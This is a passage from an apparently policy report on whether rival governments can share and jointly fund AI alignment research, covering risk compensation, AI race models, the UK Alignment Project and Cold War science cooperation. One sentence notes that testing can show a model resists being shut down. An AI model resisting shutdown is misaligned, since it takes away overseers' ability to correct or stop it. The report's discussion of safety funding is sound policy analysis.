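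### When a safety method makes a country less careful

Even if a method passes all these tests and gives the rival no extra power, sharing it might not make the world safer, because people often take more risks when they feel better protected. Economists call this risk compensation. A driver with better brakes, for example, may drive faster.

The locks on nuclear weapons may be an example. Kennedy stopped sending the weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit them with locks. With locks, the United States could safely spread them more widely across Europe. Each weapon was less likely to go off without permission, but there were more places where something could go wrong.

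Suppose a country developing a powerful AI system faces a 10% chance of a catastrophic accident if it goes slowly and a 30% chance if it goes fast. New alignment research halves both figures, to 5% and 15%. If the country keeps going slowly, its risk falls from 10% to 5%. But if it now decides to go fast, its risk rises from 10% to 15%, even though the research worked as intended.

Whether the country speeds up depends on what it gains from going faster. Suppose it counts an accident as a loss of 100. Going fast adds 20 percentage points of accident risk without the research, an expected loss of 20, and 10 points with it, an expected loss of 10.

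| Value of going fast | Pace and risk without the research | Pace and risk with the research |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Slow, 10% | Slow, 5% |
| 15 | Slow, 10% | Fast, 15% |
| 25 | Fast, 30% | Fast, 15% |

The research backfires only in the middle row, where fear of an accident was just enough to keep the country from hurrying. It helps a country with little reason to hurry, and it is even more helpful to one that was going to hurry anyway.

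With two countries, the added risk from one speeding up can cancel out the safety gained from the research. If both go slowly without the research and their accidents are independent, the chance that at least one has an accident is 19%. If both receive the research and stay slow, the chance falls to just under 10%. It returns to about 19% if one speeds up, and reaches nearly 28% if both do. A government that shares a method therefore needs some idea of whether its rival will respond by speeding up.

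A method that works equally well at any speed of development makes hurrying less dangerous and so more attractive, but some methods take time to use. Suppose a new test finds half of all dangerous faults but needs six months, which only a slow developer can spare. The risk at the slow pace falls to 5% while the risk at the fast pace stays at 30%, so a country has more reason to be patient. Research that reveals an unsuspected danger would have a similar effect. A joint fund concerned about risk compensation could give priority to both kinds of research.

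### What race models add

In the example above, a country chooses its speed without considering anyone else's. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied competition between developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The chance that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of care. An accident is equally bad for everybody, and "enmity" measures how much a team dislikes losing to a rival whose AI is safe.

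"Racing to the Precipice" finds that more enmity and more teams can both make an AI race more dangerous. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. A team that knows it is slightly behind may cut its precautions to catch up, and the leader may then cut its own to stay in front. Governments that exchange test results could therefore increase the danger, because the results could show who is ahead.

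The model holds safety knowledge fixed, but a shared safety method is easy to add. Suppose two teams know each other's skill. In the original model, the leader's level of care can be as high as its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more care than that, the other team would prefer to cut its own precautions and win. Suppose also that both teams receive a method that halves the remaining chance of an accident at any level of care. With a lead of 0.3, the results are as follows.

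| Enmity | Leader's care and accident risk without the method | Leader's care and accident risk with the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (losing to a safe rival is as bad as an accident) | 0.30, 70% | 0.30, 35% |
| 0.4 (losing to a safe rival is less bad) | 0.75, 25% | 0.30, 35% |

When enmity is at its highest, the leader has already cut its care as far as it must to stay ahead. Sharing the method doesn't change the leader's behaviour, so the risk halves. When enmity is lower, the trailing team holds back without the method because it fears causing an accident. The method removes much of that fear, so the trailing team becomes willing to gamble. The leader then has to take less care to stay ahead, and the risk rises from 25% to 35%. In this example, sharing lowers the risk if enmity is above about 0.46.

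So the bitterest rivals may gain the most safety from sharing, because they have the least caution left to lose. They are also the least likely to agree to it, because they have the strongest fear that the other side will gain more. A government in a bitter race might do better to give its rival a safety method without asking for anything in return, provided that the method adds no power, as the calculation assumes.

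Robert Trager and co-authors have more directly modeled how developers divide their effort between safety and performance. They find that competitors may respond to a safety discovery by putting more effort into performance, which can offset some or all of the benefit. Trager also co-wrote Bucknall's assessment, so someone who takes risk compensation seriously can still support sharing some kinds of research.

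These models show possible outcomes, but nobody has the figures to predict what would happen between the United States and China. The models usually assume that developers know the odds of an accident, though experts disagree widely about those odds. Armstrong and his co-authors also assume a single race with one winner. If AI improves gradually instead, a country that has a small accident may learn from it and slow down.

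In the Oxford model, the teams also have no way to agree on a pace. If each could check that the other was going slowly, a new safety method would not have to speed up the race, and both could keep its full benefit. This strengthens the case for starting with verification mechanisms, which are among the easiest things for rivals to develop together and could make it safer to share other alignment research.

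## How joint money for AI safety has held up so far

Even if rivals agreed on which research was safe to share, they would still have to fund it year after year. Friendly governments have an easier task, so if their joint funding doesn't last, joint funding from rivals probably wouldn't either. The friendly governments' record is still short, since the oldest pledge considered here dates from November 2024 and the main joint fund for alignment has awarded one round of grants.

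### The Alignment Project's first round

The British government launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. Its press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, presented the project as a way to protect national security and keep Britain's competitive edge in AI. It invited other governments, charities and companies to join. By February 2026 six more funders had joined, and the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million made up nearly half of the increase. Australia's safety institute was the only government body among the new funders.

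Researchers were eager to take part. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 applications. The winning projects come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

At the average grant of about £450,000, the launch money would have paid for 33 projects and the later money for the other 27. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's grant as a way to fund more projects that experts had already vetted. The fund therefore seems to have been short of money rather than good proposals.

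Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes the four Canadian projects. In one, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is looking for ways to estimate how often a language model fails when the failures are too rare to appear in ordinary tests. If a model does something dangerous once in every million requests, a test with 10,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of catching it, but the model would do it about 1,000 times in a billion requests. Companies have some reason to study this, but a government that must decide whether a model is safe enough needs an estimate from someone who isn't selling the model.

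### Who paid for it

By August 2026, UK AISI listed 16 funders. Six are public bodies or research organisations through which Britain, Canada and Australia contribute. Four are technology companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI), and the other six are charities and private investors. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is on the list, although the White House had called for similar research funding a week before the launch, according to Transformer.

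Canada pledged $1 million, which is a little over £500,000, or about 2% of the £27 million. The pledge is in Canadian dollars, since Deeth Williams Wall, a Canadian law firm, gives the whole launch fund as $29 million. Each of Canada's four projects receives $165,000 for one year and may get a second year. The first year costs $660,000, which leaves enough to extend only two of them.

The British announcements omit how much Britain and Australia paid. OpenAI and Canada together account for about £6 million, which leaves £21 million for everyone else. Britain's share must be less than that, since Australia, three other companies and several charities also contributed.

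The fund's partners search for projects together through a single application process, but each can still decide which projects its own money supports. Under the rules in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder may score proposals by its own criteria and set its own terms for the grants it pays for. This makes the fund easier to join but also easier to leave, because a government that leaves mainly stops paying its own researchers.

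Ministers gave economic as well as security reasons for paying. When Britain announced the grants, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to people using AI and said alignment research would help remove it. His Canadian counterpart, Evan Solomon, said the grants would build "long-term economic resilience". BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* notes that Solomon has also pressed Canadian companies to adopt AI quickly. The project therefore shows that friendly governments will pay for alignment research, but it is weaker evidence that they do so because they fear a catastrophe.

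### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the institute said that applications for a second round would open that summer, and in March UK AISI still expected them to. By mid-August its website said that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The notice gave no reason, but said that the institute expected to run further academic grant programmes.

There are several possible reasons besides a loss of interest. The institute may be redesigning the fund, since the same page says that the funders may consider larger projects. Running a round also takes a lot of work. Under the timetable, each of the 101 shortlisted applicants had four weeks with a research sponsor, who helped to improve the proposal. The institute may also want to see results first, since most of the projects had been running for less than a year. Or it may not have had enough money, because a second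 round of the same size would need most of the funders to give again.

The British government is unlikely to have lost interest in AI safety in general, because in October it announced a large increase in the institute's own funding. It may, however, no longer want a joint fund.

The Alignment Project has therefore not passed the first test of lasting funding, renewal after the first round, though another round could still open in 2027. It has also not faced a change of government, because the parties that governed Britain, Canada and Australia when the fund began were still in office in the autumn of 2026.

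If British academic grants replace the joint rounds, the research could continue without the other countries' money. Two British schemes show how this might work. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offers up to £200,000 each to university and non-profit researchers in Britain and abroad. The fund has £5 million in total, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. *Grants* also describes a scheme that supports 20 projects on how AI failures could disrupt systems such as banking and energy. Both schemes began before the Alignment Project, so neither was set up to replace it.

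Britain pays for the Challenge Fund, and foreign scientists may apply. That avoids negotiations over who contributes what, but the research depends on one country's willingness to keep paying.

### What became of the first pledges

The first joint pledges came in November 2024, when Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. In their founding statement, published by Canada's industry department (ISED, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024), the members planned to work together on research, testing, guidance, and helping more countries take part. They qualified all four plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and they did not set up a joint fund.

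Some members and charities promised money at the launch. SIIA (2024), an American software industry association, reported a total of more than $11 million. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) allocated $3.8 million, and South Korea pledged $7.2 million over four years. These two sums add up to $11 million, so the total seems to combine a single American payment with four years of Korean ones, which average $1.8 million a year.

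Most of this money was for dealing with synthetic content (text, images, sound and video made by AI), and little was for alignment. Better ways to detect fake videos would help against fraud and propaganda, but they would not keep an AI system under human control. USAID's share was for AI safety work in partner countries.

Trump took office two months after the American pledge and froze most foreign aid on his first day. By July 2025 USAID had stopped working as a separate agency. It had little time to spend the $3.8 million, so much of the money may never have reached researchers. SIIA had already warned that the American safety institute's future was uncertain, because Congress had not passed a law to establish it and Trump had promised to repeal the executive order behind it.

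South Korea also changed presidents, in June 2025, when most of its four-year pledge remained. The money is for research and development, much of which probably takes place in Korea, so a new government has more reason to keep paying than it would for aid to other countries, which has few defenders at home.

At the same time, the institutes and their network were dropping "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suggests a narrower job, the science of testing AI systems. A network with that name would be easier for the Trump administration to support than one with "safety" in its title. Testing can show that a model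 resists being shut down, but learning how to build one that doesn't takes further research.

The network can keep going without much money, because joint tests mostly need staff time. It is therefore a good example of lasting cooperation but offers little evidence about lasting funding. Only three of its ten founding members, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, pay into the Alignment Project, though the project was open to the others. Grants went to researchers in at least five countries whose governments did not contribute. This looks like free-riding, but some of those governments may prefer to fund their own scientists. American researchers also won grants, and American companies and charities paid for part of the fund.

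### What friendly governments have joined together to fund

Friendly governments have funded AI jointly more readily when doing so helps them compete with China. The foreign ministers of the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia) met in Atlanta on 31 October 2026 and announced more than $85 million in technical and financial help to spread "trusted AI" across the Indo-Pacific. That is more than twice the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million).

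The Quad has so far only promised its money. The ministers "expressed their intent" to provide it, according to The Tribune's *Quad unveils $85 million trusted AI initiative*. They did not say how much each country would pay or how they would divide the money, according to The Tribune's *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans*.

In this context, "trusted" seems to refer to who supplies the technology, not to whether an AI system will do what its operators intend. When the Quad leaders met in Manila on 17 November, Trump said he wanted the technology "dominated by nations that share our values". The Straits Times' *Trump makes AI push with Quad leaders as China rivalry grows* reports that he also announced an accelerator to promote AI projects. The announcement sets aside no money for alignment research, though a country that received the help could use some of it to make its systems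 safer.

Two days before the Manila meeting, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to protect the supply chains behind AI. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

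Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) gives the full text of the agreement. The signatories agree that each country is safer when all of them protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and data networks. They plan five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of AI. They promise no money and do not mention alignment.

The reasoning is still close to Fox's. The governments say they share a national-security interest that none of them can protect alone. Six of the ten also helped to found the network of safety institutes. But the danger they describe is mainly that hostile outsiders might steal technology or interrupt supplies. Friendly governments can unite more easily against an outside threat than against the risk that one of their own companies will lose control of an AI system.

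The declaration could also make it harder to share alignment research with China. Its definition of sensitive technology includes knowledge that would give a hostile country a meaningful military advantage. A training method that makes AI agents follow long orders more reliably might qualify. If the working groups interpreted the definition broadly, a member that wanted to share such a method with China might first have to persuade nine or more partners.

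### What it means that companies pay

Companies can move faster than governments and sometimes promise more. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI, has pledged British researchers $250 million worth of computing power for work on the safety and security of AI agents. It will provide $50 million worth a year for five years through British cloud companies, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. The recipients include projects led by Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London.

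On paper, one year of this pledge is worth more than the whole Alignment Project. But computing power is usually valued at the price a customer would pay, which may be well above what it costs the company to provide. It also can't pay salaries. A researcher who needs to train many models would find it very useful, but a mathematician working on a proof might hardly use it.

The five-year commitment is the longest considered here, and it depends on Nvidia rather than an annual vote. Nvidia has its own reasons to give. It profits when people trust AI enough to buy more of it, and researchers who learn to work with its chips may go on using them. That could make Nvidia a reliable funder while business is good. But in a downturn it might look for savings at the same time as other AI companies, so a fund that relied on several of them could lose much of its money at once.

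The Alignment Project would be exposed to this. OpenAI's grant is 21% of the project's £27 million. If that total includes Amazon's offer of up to £5 million in computing credits, the two companies provide up to 39% of it. If both left, a second round of the same size would need about £10 million from other funders.

Company money also raises doubts about a fund's independence. OpenAI says its grant does not influence how the fund chooses projects, and Renaissance Philanthropy, a charity, helps administer the money. These arrangements protect individual decisions, but a fund that hopes for another grant may become less willing to support research that embarrasses the company, even if nobody at the company asks it to hold back. A fund could reduce this risk by asking for several years' money in advance, or by limiting each company's share to, say, 10%.

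The main difficulty for the claim about national interests is that a company's payment is evidence of the company's own motives. OpenAI may want to prevent a catastrophe, make its products more reliable or improve its reputation, but none of these motives shows that the American government considers alignment research worth funding with other countries. Charities' payments don't show this either. Their early support can help a fund get started and give it time to prove itself, but governments may also see it as a reason to wait.

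Charities and companies can still help governments cooperate. They might cover a fund's shared running costs, such as reviewing proposals, so that each government pays only for projects it has approved. But American companies' money could be awkward in a fund that included China. The Chinese government would have to accept that companies it competes with were helping to pay for project selection, and the US government might not want those companies to subsidise Chinese laboratories.

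### The national alternative

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute, more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding. The money is for testing AI systems, research and technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not say how many years the funding covers or how much of it will go to alignment research.

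The same package included £165 million to protect against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber defence programmes. With the institute's money, the total for security is £415 million. The statement names no other government as a contributor and includes a promise to make Britain less dependent on other countries. But the package does rely on two foreign companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which will provide up to £200 million in credits to use their models at a new biosecurity laboratory.

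Fox expected a frightening event to bring in money for alignment research, and fear may have prompted the British package. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to growing concern about AI after a series of security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. The government must have prepared most of the package before then, but the earlier incidents may well have influenced it. The money went to Britain's own institute and defences, and the second round of the joint fund had not yet opened.

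National funding is simpler because the institute can use the money without foreign partners' agreement. It can still publish what it learns, though other governments could then free-ride on Britain's spending.

Few countries have shown the same willingness to pay. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the research programme of Canada's safety institute awarded C$2.4 million in 2025. That is more than twice what Canada pledged to the Alignment Project, but only about 1% of Britain's extra £120 million. If countries rely on national programmes alone, the research will probably reflect the priorities of the few that can afford large ones. Some of it may also stay secret, because a security institute has less reason to publish than a joint fund whose partners all expect to see the results.

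### How far the money is from the target

These arrangements differ so much that their headline figures are hard to compare.

| Arrangement | Amount | Who pays | Purpose | Duration | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | Britain, Canada, Australia, companies, charities and investors | Alignment research | One round so far; Canadian grants last one year, with a possible second | Second round promised for summer 2026, then called unlikely that year |
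| Pledges at the network's launch | Over $11 million | Mainly USAID and South Korea | Mainly synthetic content | Four years for South Korea's share | USAID has closed; South Korea's pledge runs to about 2028 |
| Quad initiative | Over $85 million | The four members; shares not stated | Access to "trusted AI" | Not stated | Too early to tell |
| San Francisco Declaration | None | Nobody | Protecting supply chains and infrastructure | Not stated | No money to renew |
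| Nvidia's pledge | $250 million in computing power | Nvidia | Safety and security of AI agents | Five years | Too early to tell |
| Extra money for Britain's institute | £120 million (about $160 million) | Britain | Testing, research and standards | Not stated | Up to later British budgets |

Only the Alignment Project is both jointly funded and mainly for alignment. If its £27 million covers two years, it provides about $18 million a year. The Global Alignment Fund that Fox proposed would need $3.6 billion a year, or 200 times as much. Counting all of Nvidia's computing power as alignment research would raise the current total to $68 million a year. If Britain also spent its whole extra £120 million on alignment in a single year, the total would be about $228 million, a sixteenth of the target.

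Britain's economy is worth roughly $4 trillion a year, so it would contribute about $240 million annually under Fox's plan. The extra money for its institute would cover two thirds of one year's contribution. The plan's cost is therefore not far above what at least one government will spend on AI safety when it keeps control of the money. Canada, whose economy is a little over half the size of Britain's, would contribute about $130 million a year, and it pledged less than 1% of that amount to the Alignment Project.

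## How long rivals have paid for joint research in other fields

Only friendly governments have paid into a joint fund for alignment research, so evidence about rivals has to come from other fields. Since the 1970s the United States has paid for joint work with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, sometimes for decades. The money has gone from one rival to the other, into a common budget, into parts for a shared machine, or to each country's own scientists. Some of these arrangements paid for more equipment than research, but each tested whether a government would keep paying for something that also helped a rival.

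### One rival pays the other

In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow raised fears that the Soviet Union would lose control of its nuclear weapons. Three months later Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget helping the Soviet Union, or any successor, to transport, guard and destroy the weapons. The programme became known as Nunn-Lugar, after the senators who proposed it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* quotes William Perry, a former defence secretary, calling it "defense by other means".

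Perry's phrase helps explain why the United States kept paying despite the rivalry. Each missile Russia scrapped with American help was one fewer it could aim at the United States. Alignment research doesn't offer this advantage, since it would make a rival's AI safer without removing any of it.

The programme lasted more than 20 years, partly because its supporters kept finding new reasons for it. It began as an emergency measure, became a way to keep weapons from terrorists, and later paid for work in Africa, the Middle East and Asia. For 2013 the Obama administration still requested around $880 million for Russia and the other former Soviet states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. This request from one country was about a quarter of what Fox wanted 11 countries to spend on alignment.

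Dvorkin (2015), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, recalls that Republicans wanted to curtail the programme during George W. Bush's first term, arguing that Russia was investing heavily in its nuclear arsenal and could afford to dismantle its old weapons itself. The United States cut the funding in 2002 and later restored it. The Republicans had a point, because if America pays $100 million for something Russia would have done anyway, Russia can spend that money on new missiles. American funding for Chinese alignment research could likewise free Chinese money for building more powerful AI.

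Russia eventually stopped the work. The agreement behind the programme expired in June 2013, by which time Russia could pay for much of the work and didn't want American contractors in its military facilities. The Arms Control Association notes that Russian nationalists also resented the relationship between donor and recipient. The US Energy Department kept helping to protect nuclear material until December 2014, when Russian officials said that Rosatom, the state atomic energy company, would accept no more help at some sensitive sites. Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015) links the decision to the events of 2014 in Ukraine.

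Russia still had weapons-grade uranium and plutonium to guard, and a law that Congress passed that month would have let the work continue until 2018. The danger remained and some of the money was still available, but Russia no longer wanted the money. Years of joint work had reduced the danger, though, and Russia could now pay for its own guards and alarms.

Through the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, foreign governments paid weapons scientists to do civilian research because they feared that scientists without salaries would sell their skills to hostile states or terrorists. The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States agreed in 1992 to set up the centre, and Norway, South Korea and Canada later joined as funders, according to the National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center*.

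According to its first director, Glenn Schweitzer (2012), the centre's founders needed more than two years to negotiate the agreement, and the Russian parliament was not prepared to ratify it. The centre therefore opened on a temporary basis and operated that way for 18 years. It received more than $1 billion from abroad, and by 2001 its annual budget exceeded $70 million. More than 30,000 former weapons scientists took part.

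The centre came closest of all these arrangements to the fund Fox has in mind, because several governments paid for research grants through one organisation. Individual grants were modest. The US State Department spent $160 million on 720 projects in Russia, an average of about $220,000 each, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013).

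Foreign contributions began to fall in 2003. As Russia's economy recovered, its officials came to see the centre as a distraction, and some called it a "competitor" to their own programmes. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* reports that they also complained about its tax-free status and worried about espionage. Western governments wanted Russia to pay more. Schweitzer thought the decisive factor was probably that nobody in the Russian government would take responsibility for the centre. Its patron, Rosatom, had found more profitable business. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave.

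A sister centre in Ukraine lost its American funding in January 2026, when Trump withdrew the United States from 66 international organisations, according to Militarnyi's *USA Stopped Co-Financing Ukrainian Science and Technology Center*. The European Union still funds it. Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026) points out that unpaid scientists might still sell their expertise, and that the war has made their position less secure. Rivalry can't explain this withdrawal, since Ukraine is not America's rival.

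### A common budget

President Lyndon Johnson proposed the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) as a bridge between the two sides in the Cold War, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, supported him. After years of negotiation, scientific organisations from 12 countries founded it in 1972, according to IIASA's *Science Diplomacy*. Scientists from East and West worked there, near Vienna, on subjects such as energy, acid rain and world food trade.

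The United States and the Soviet Union each contributed $2.3 million, according to Meadows (1987), a newspaper column by Donella Meadows, an American environmental scientist who had worked with the institute's researchers. In March 1982 President Reagan wrote to the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, that American support would end that year. His letter is in the Reagan Library's *International Institute for Applied System Analysis*, a folder of White House and State Department papers.

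Reagan gave several reasons. Money for international science was short, and he thought other programmes served American science better. He complained that the Soviet bloc had used the institute to gain access to Western scientists, methods and data and offered nothing comparable in return. He also mentioned a recent espionage case involving a Soviet member of staff, and said that Soviet-backed oppression in Poland made these problems particularly worrying. The oppression in Poland was unrelated to research on acid rain, but it made a shared budget with Moscow harder to defend.

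The institute's supporters spent years trying to win the money back. In October 1985 its director asked the US National Science Foundation for $500,000 a year for three years, and Congress put $500,000 in the next budget. The foundation wanted to pay, and the State Department was willing to agree if the foundation dealt with the risk of Soviet spying. Intelligence reviewers warned that the Soviets might put the institute's modelling to military use and gain access to supercomputers, though they saw a possible American gain in theoretical mathematics. The National Security Council then insisted on a further review.

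Meadows writes that the request stayed there for nearly a year, and that the White House refused the money in March 1987 without giving a security reason. She found the spying charge laughable, because the institute's computers were antiquated and nobody locked the offices. Her column is partisan, and outsiders could not easily judge the dispute because the intelligence assessment was secret. But one reluctant office was able to stop the money even though Congress, the foundation and eventually the State Department were all ready to let it through.

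The institute survived because other countries kept paying. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences raised private money to keep the United States a member for about a decade, according to the Academy's *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*. A grant record on Grantome shows that President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1989 that the institute deserved American support. Full government funding returned in 1992, after the Cold War had ended.

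Fox hoped that a cheap fund would attract few opponents, but a small budget may also be easy to cancel. Because the American contribution to the institute was small, Reagan could cancel it with almost no consequences for himself.

### Parts for a shared machine

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. The idea came out of talks between Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, while Reagan's officials were still blocking money for the institute near Vienna. The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the current agreement in 2006. The EU covers about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each, mostly by making parts at home and shipping them to France.

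This way of paying has two political advantages. Each government spends most of its money on its own companies, and a member that leaves before finishing its parts leaves a gap in the machine. ITER has survived serious strains. The United States pulled out in the late 1990s, when the reactor was still a design, and came back in 2003. For 2008, Congress provided about $11 million of the $160 million the administration had requested for ITER. Russia stayed in after invading Ukraine in 2022 and delivered a large magnet it had built for the reactor.

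Long-lasting projects do not always succeed, however. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies may overtake it. When seven partners make parts that have to fit together, each can delay all the others. Alignment research has few such parts. Governments could build a shared testing centre this way, but scientists can use each other's papers and safety software even if one country never delivers its share.

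### Each side pays its own researchers

The United States and China set up the Clean Energy Research Center in 2009 to work on cleaner coal, electric vehicles and efficient buildings. It had $150 million for its first five years, half from each country. The center stated on its website that each country's money would support only that country's institutions and researchers, so the funding was parallel even though the research plans were joint.

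About half the $150 million came from companies and other partners. If they gave in the same proportion in both countries, each government spent about $7.5 million a year. The US government's other clean energy programmes with China were small too. *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that American agencies committed about $97 million to all such cooperation over eight years.

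The two governments renewed the Center in 2014 for another five years, according to the World Resources Institute's *U.S.-China Clean Energy Collaboration*. They also added new subjects, including water and energy, which was to receive $50 million over five years. The US Energy Department offered $12.5 million, its American partners agreed to at least match that, and China pledged as much as both together, Breaking Energy's *Department of Energy Selects U.C. Berkeley to Lead Consortium* (2015) reports.

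The research was less productive overall than expected, according to preliminary findings in the conference paper *Gains from Collaborative R&D*, although many projects successfully combined what each country did best. One of the largest barriers was the difference between the two countries' intellectual property rules. American companies were also reluctant to share technology they already owned, according to the auditors' report, as quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *DOE-Backed 'Clean Energy' Projects Hampered By Fears China Will Steal Tech*.

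Still, the Center lasted for about a decade. It continued through Trump's first term and a trade war with China, and ended under Biden. Joanna Lewis, an academic who has studied it, blames its end on political pressure, particularly in Washington. It survived three of the tests set out at the beginning: a first renewal, a change of government and a serious dispute. But $7.5 million a year from each government was not a large sum for energy research.

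### The nuclear laboratories

In July 1994 the State Department approved an exchange between America's nuclear weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos and had pressed for the exchange, recounts it in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). He is an interested party, but he also records what went wrong.

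The two countries paid separately here too. Prindle emphasised that the exchange involved "no money being sent to China" and cost much less than a similar programme with Russia (*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, 1998). In the exchange's main project, scientists demonstrated in Beijing how to guard and keep track of nuclear material. The Chinese provided the building, the material and instruments to measure it, and the Americans brought sensors, an alarm display and software.

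Both sides limited what they shared. A Chinese institute declined to join the Americans in studying tremors from mine explosions because the data might have revealed the size of past nuclear tests. In October 1994, while Hecker was visiting the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons, the academy tested one in another part of the country without his knowledge. Washington had turned down a proposal to give China the kind of nuclear lock it had described to Moscow.

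Each side had some reason for caution. Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, had visited China's test site as a private citizen and taken rock samples home with his hosts' permission. Information that American visitors gathered about the site's geology and tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*.

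The exchange collapsed in 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a House committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen secret information on seven American warheads. The committee suspected the scientific exchanges, but *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* says that elaborate controls had been in place from the start. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that espionage had given China classified information and had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel saw possible value in the laboratory contacts and asked for a separate assessment of them. Hecker says that nobody has ever proved the accusations of spying at Los Alamos.

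The danger that had justified the exchange remained, and after the attacks of September 2001 both governments worried more about nuclear terrorism. In 2004 the Chinese weapons scientists wanted to restart the exchange. Their superiors asked for an official American letter stating that the earlier exchange had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear security agency, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The United States never sent the letter, and neither Bush nor Obama restored the exchange.

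Some of the work continued through other channels. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese civilian agencies improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites. So the two governments still cared about the danger and could act on it together when the work was practical and the weapons laboratories had little visible role. But the Americans lost their direct connection to the Chinese weapons complex, and Hecker does not know how many of the security improvements reached it.

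### A fixed scale for the ozone layer

Governments created the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund in 1990 to help poorer countries stop making and using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It pays mainly for converting factories and training officials. Richer countries contribute in fixed shares, based on the scale the United Nations uses for its budget, and negotiate a new total every three years. The total was $240 million for 1991–93 and $965 million for 2024–26. The 2024–26 total comes to about $320 million a year, roughly a tenth of the alignment fund Fox proposed.

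China has received money from the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund for decades, so American taxpayers have helped to re-equip Chinese factories. Of all the cases, this is the best precedent for a pooled fund that includes the United States and China. George H. W. Bush's administration opposed the fund until 1990, while China and India would not join the protocol without financial help. An executive committee with equal numbers of members from richer and poorer countries decides how to spend the money, which makes it harder for either group to dominate.

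Circumstances have also favoured the fund. Chemical companies in rich countries could gain from the change because they had substitutes to sell, and refrigerators that spare the ozone layer give no army an advantage. Even with a fixed scale of contributions, Russia went for years without paying its share.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the seven arrangements. Its sensitivity ratings are rough judgements of how much the shared knowledge could have helped a rival's armed forces or companies.

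| Arrangement | Who paid | Amount | How long | Common concern | Sensitivity | What ended or shrank it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn-Lugar in Russia | The United States | $400 million to start; $880 million requested for all former Soviet states for 2013 | 1991–2014 | Loss or theft of weapons | High | Russia recovered, disliked foreign access and quarrelled with Washington over Ukraine |
| Science centre in Moscow | Mainly the United States, the EU and Japan | Over $1 billion in all | About 20 years | Scientists selling their skills | High | Russia recovered, and no official there defended it |
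| IIASA | Members, with equal American and Soviet shares | $2.3 million a year from each superpower | American money 1972–82 and from 1992 | Environment, energy and food | Low | Fear of spying, tight budgets and Poland |
| ITER | Seven partners, mostly in parts | Billions of dollars | Since 2006 | A new source of energy | Low to moderate | Still running, but very late |
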